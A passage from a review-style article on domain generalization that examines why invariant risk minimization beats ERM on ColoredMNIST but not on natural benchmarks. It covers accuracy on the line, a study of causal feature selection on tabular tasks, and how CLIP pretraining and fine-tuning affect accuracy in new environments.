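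DomainBed cannot test the environment threshold, because nobody varied the number of training environments while holding the rest fixed. ColoredMNIST is the only dataset with a planted, reversing shortcut, and that shortcut probably has one dimension. The reversal and the low dimension therefore explain IRM's success there equally well. Zhou and colleagues favor the explanation about dimensions, suggesting that the task is easier for invariance methods when the shortcut is low-dimensional and shifts strongly, as in ColoredMNIST, than when the shifts are subtle and high-dimensional, as in DomainBed. But they did not measure the dimension of the DomainBed shifts.

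Label noise could also explain why ColoredMNIST is the exception. According to the finite-sample analysis in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, noise makes ERM rely more on shortcuts, while some methods designed for new environments are less affected by it. ColoredMNIST has far more label noise than most image collections probably have. VLCS provides a weak test of this explanation, because Teterwak and colleagues removed 12.4% of its images as probably mislabeled, the highest share in their five datasets. On VLCS, IRM beats ERM by 1.0 point with ordinary selection but trails it by 0.9 and 0.7 points with the other two selection rules, so IRM has no consistent advantage.

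Comparing total accuracy can rarely separate such causes. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into components instead. The experiments that fitted a new last layer to frozen features were a simple version of this.

### When using the shortcut pays

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing shortcuts. Their evidence is that, across many models, higher accuracy in the training environments goes with higher accuracy in the test environment, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern should not hold if relying on a shortcut raised training accuracy and seriously harmed test accuracy.

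For that to happen, the shortcut has to reverse at test time or become much weaker, as *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* explains. The earlier Gaussian example, with one invariant and two environmental features, shows how much weaker. Consider rules that take the sign of $z_c + w(z_1 + z_2)$, where $w$ sets how much the rule relies on the shortcut. In training, the means of $z_1$ and $z_2$ for a positive example add up to 2. The accuracies are:

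| Weight $w$ | Training (sum 2) | Half strength (sum 1) | Reversed at half strength (sum −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (invariant rule) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 92.1% | 88.1% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 94.9% | 89.0% | 65.8% |
| 1 (ERM) | 95.8% | 87.6% | 50.0% |

When the shortcut is at half strength, every rule that uses it beats the invariant rule. An invariance objective that worked perfectly would score 3.5 points lower than ERM, which would count as a failure on a benchmark. In the earlier calculation, ERM fell behind the invariant rule only when the sum dropped below about 0.73. If the shortcut reverses, the rule that did best in training does worst at test time.

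Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading benchmarks and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

Other researchers had noticed the same gap in the data. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked that in every dataset except ColoredMNIST, the images differ between environments but the relation between image and label probably does not. *OoD Bench* (2022) notes that most research had focused on datasets where the inputs look different in each environment, and that correlations that reverse had received attention only recently.

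Accuracy on the line can still hide harmful shortcuts, because a larger or better-trained network may be more accurate overall even if a shortcut harms its accuracy on some images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search test data for examples that break this pattern. They found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of a test set, on which models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. Natural benchmarks therefore do contain harmful shortcuts that average accuracy conceals. Comparing IRM with ERM on these subsets would be a fairer test than comparing them on the full data, as long as the subsets also break the pattern for models that weren't used to select them.

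### Giving a model only the causes

If the main difficulty is finding the invariant features, a model that receives them from an expert should do well in new environments. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a version of this prediction on tabular data, where each column has a known meaning, using 16 classification tasks from areas such as health, employment and education.

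For each task, Nastl and Hardt used published research and expert advice to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target. "Arguably causal" features include the causal ones and others that plausibly influence the target. "Anti-causal" features are effects of the target. In the diabetes prediction task, for instance, the environments are racial groups. Education and former smoking are causal, current smoking is only arguably causal because a diagnosis may lead people to quit, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. They trained many kinds of model on each set of features, with 50 tuning trials per method.

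In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the test environments, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Models with only causal features also did not lose less accuracy in new environments than models with all the features, and in seven tasks they lost significantly more.

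The anti-causal features most closely resemble the shortcuts in the linear theory. Used alone, they predicted no better than a constant in any of the five tasks that had them, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the test environment. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved test accuracy in all five.

This study rules out some explanations that image benchmarks leave open. It selects features by hand, without an invariance penalty, so the results cannot come from too few environments, a vanished penalty or an optimizer that misses the invariant solution. Even a method that found the causes perfectly would have had no advantage on these tasks. One reason, Nastl and Hardt suggest, is that if environments differ only in how common each type of input is, the same classifier is best in all of them, and it uses every informative feature. Their simulations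 also show that a shift has to be strong before causal features give the best test accuracy.

The study's main weakness is that it equates causal features with stable ones. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that several of the causal features relate differently to the target in different environments, while some non-causal features are stable. On this reading, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction do not hold in these data, not that stable predictors generalize badly. Nastl and Hardt's one exception is consistent with this. In a task about whether students answer questions correctly, some models did better without the feature for the skill being tested, even though that skill is clearly a cause of correct answers.

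IRM looks for stable features, whether or not they are causal, so in principle it could have kept the useful non-causal features. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and V-REx on the eight tasks with enough training environments. Neither objective improved on ordinary models with arguably causal features on any of them. Either the methods had found something like the causal features, or their predictions were weak. Measuring how much the networks relied on each feature would help to tell which.

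### How pretraining could change the assumptions

Large vision and language models are first trained on broad data and then adapted to a task. This could make three assumptions behind the failure results less likely to hold: that there are few environments, that the network has poor features for the task, and that it memorizes its training set.

Web data come from a huge number of sources, and ordinary training may benefit from this variety without any environment labels. Suppose the $d_e$ coordinates of each environmental mean in the Gaussian model are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. After pooling $E$ environments, the average of their means has a length of about $\sqrt{d_e/E}$. With 100 dimensions, the length is about 10 for one environment, 1 for 100, and 0.1 for 10,000. Once $E$ is well above $d_e$, the weights that ERM gives to the environmental features shrink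 in proportion to this length. The decline has no sharp threshold, and it leaves less for IRM to correct as the number of environments grows.

This argument holds only if shortcuts cancel out across sources. If cows stand on grass in most photographs from every country, averaging over more data estimates that shared bias more precisely instead of removing it. Salaudeen makes a related point in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, warning against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

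Pretraining can also give a network invariant features that it would not learn from a small dataset. In DomainBed, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-50 raised ERM's average accuracy on the five natural datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%. CORAL, the best of the other 13 algorithms, added only 1.3 points to the ERM result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that accuracy in new environments depends mainly on the pretrained network's ImageNet accuracy.

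Pretraining's effect on memorization is harder to predict. A network that already recognizes the relevant objects can fit a new dataset with small changes to its weights, without memorizing as many individual images. But large networks usually have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples. If fine-tuning continues until the network fits every example, the IRMv1 penalty can vanish just as it does without pretraining.

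### Evidence from pretrained models

Teterwak and colleagues studied which test images benefit from pretraining. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely CLIP's representation of each image in the five natural datasets matched its representation of the correct label. They removed images with very low scores, which often had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text. They divided the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned images.

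The table gives average accuracy in the test environments. MIRO and CLIPood are fine-tuning methods that keep the network close to its pretrained state. The last row shows results for a network that also trained on images from the test environment.

| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Terra Incognita, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% | 33.2% |
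| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Trained on test environment too | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% | 92.4% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made CLIP 6 points worse on average than no fine-tuning, and CORAL did not prevent this. Both probably damaged useful features that CLIP already had. The linear-Gaussian model cannot represent this failure because its features are fixed. This failure also suggests changing the pretrained network less as a remedy, rather than adding more environments.

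The gains from pretraining are largest for images that were already well aligned in CLIP. On these images, CLIPood's accuracy was within about 6 points of that of the network with access to the test environment, but on poorly aligned images it was almost 19 points behind. Part of CLIPood's drop between the two groups occurs because the poorly aligned images are harder, since the other network also lost 15 points.

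Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, has the largest remaining gap. Even CLIPood was 34 points behind the network trained on images from the test locations, so broad pretraining has not solved generalization to new locations.

Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as a new environment. Teterwak and colleagues found evidence that CLIP's training data include images from the test domains. CLIP may therefore score well on sketches because it was trained on many of them, rather than because it learned something invariant from photographs and paintings. However, a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbor in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly, and much less well than the match between image and label did.

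Teterwak and colleagues did not test IRM or V-REx, and we cannot infer how either would perform from CORAL's result, because CORAL compares environments without using the labels. Their study provides strong evidence about pretraining, but little about whether the failure results for IRM apply to large vision models.

The earlier experiments with language models are also hard to compare because they used different tasks and shortcuts as well as different models. IRM barely helped Gemma-2B but greatly helped a frozen DistilBERT, so we cannot tell from these results whether more pretraining makes IRM more useful or less necessary. Testing this would require applying the same objectives to several sizes of one model family, with a shortcut that reverses at test time.
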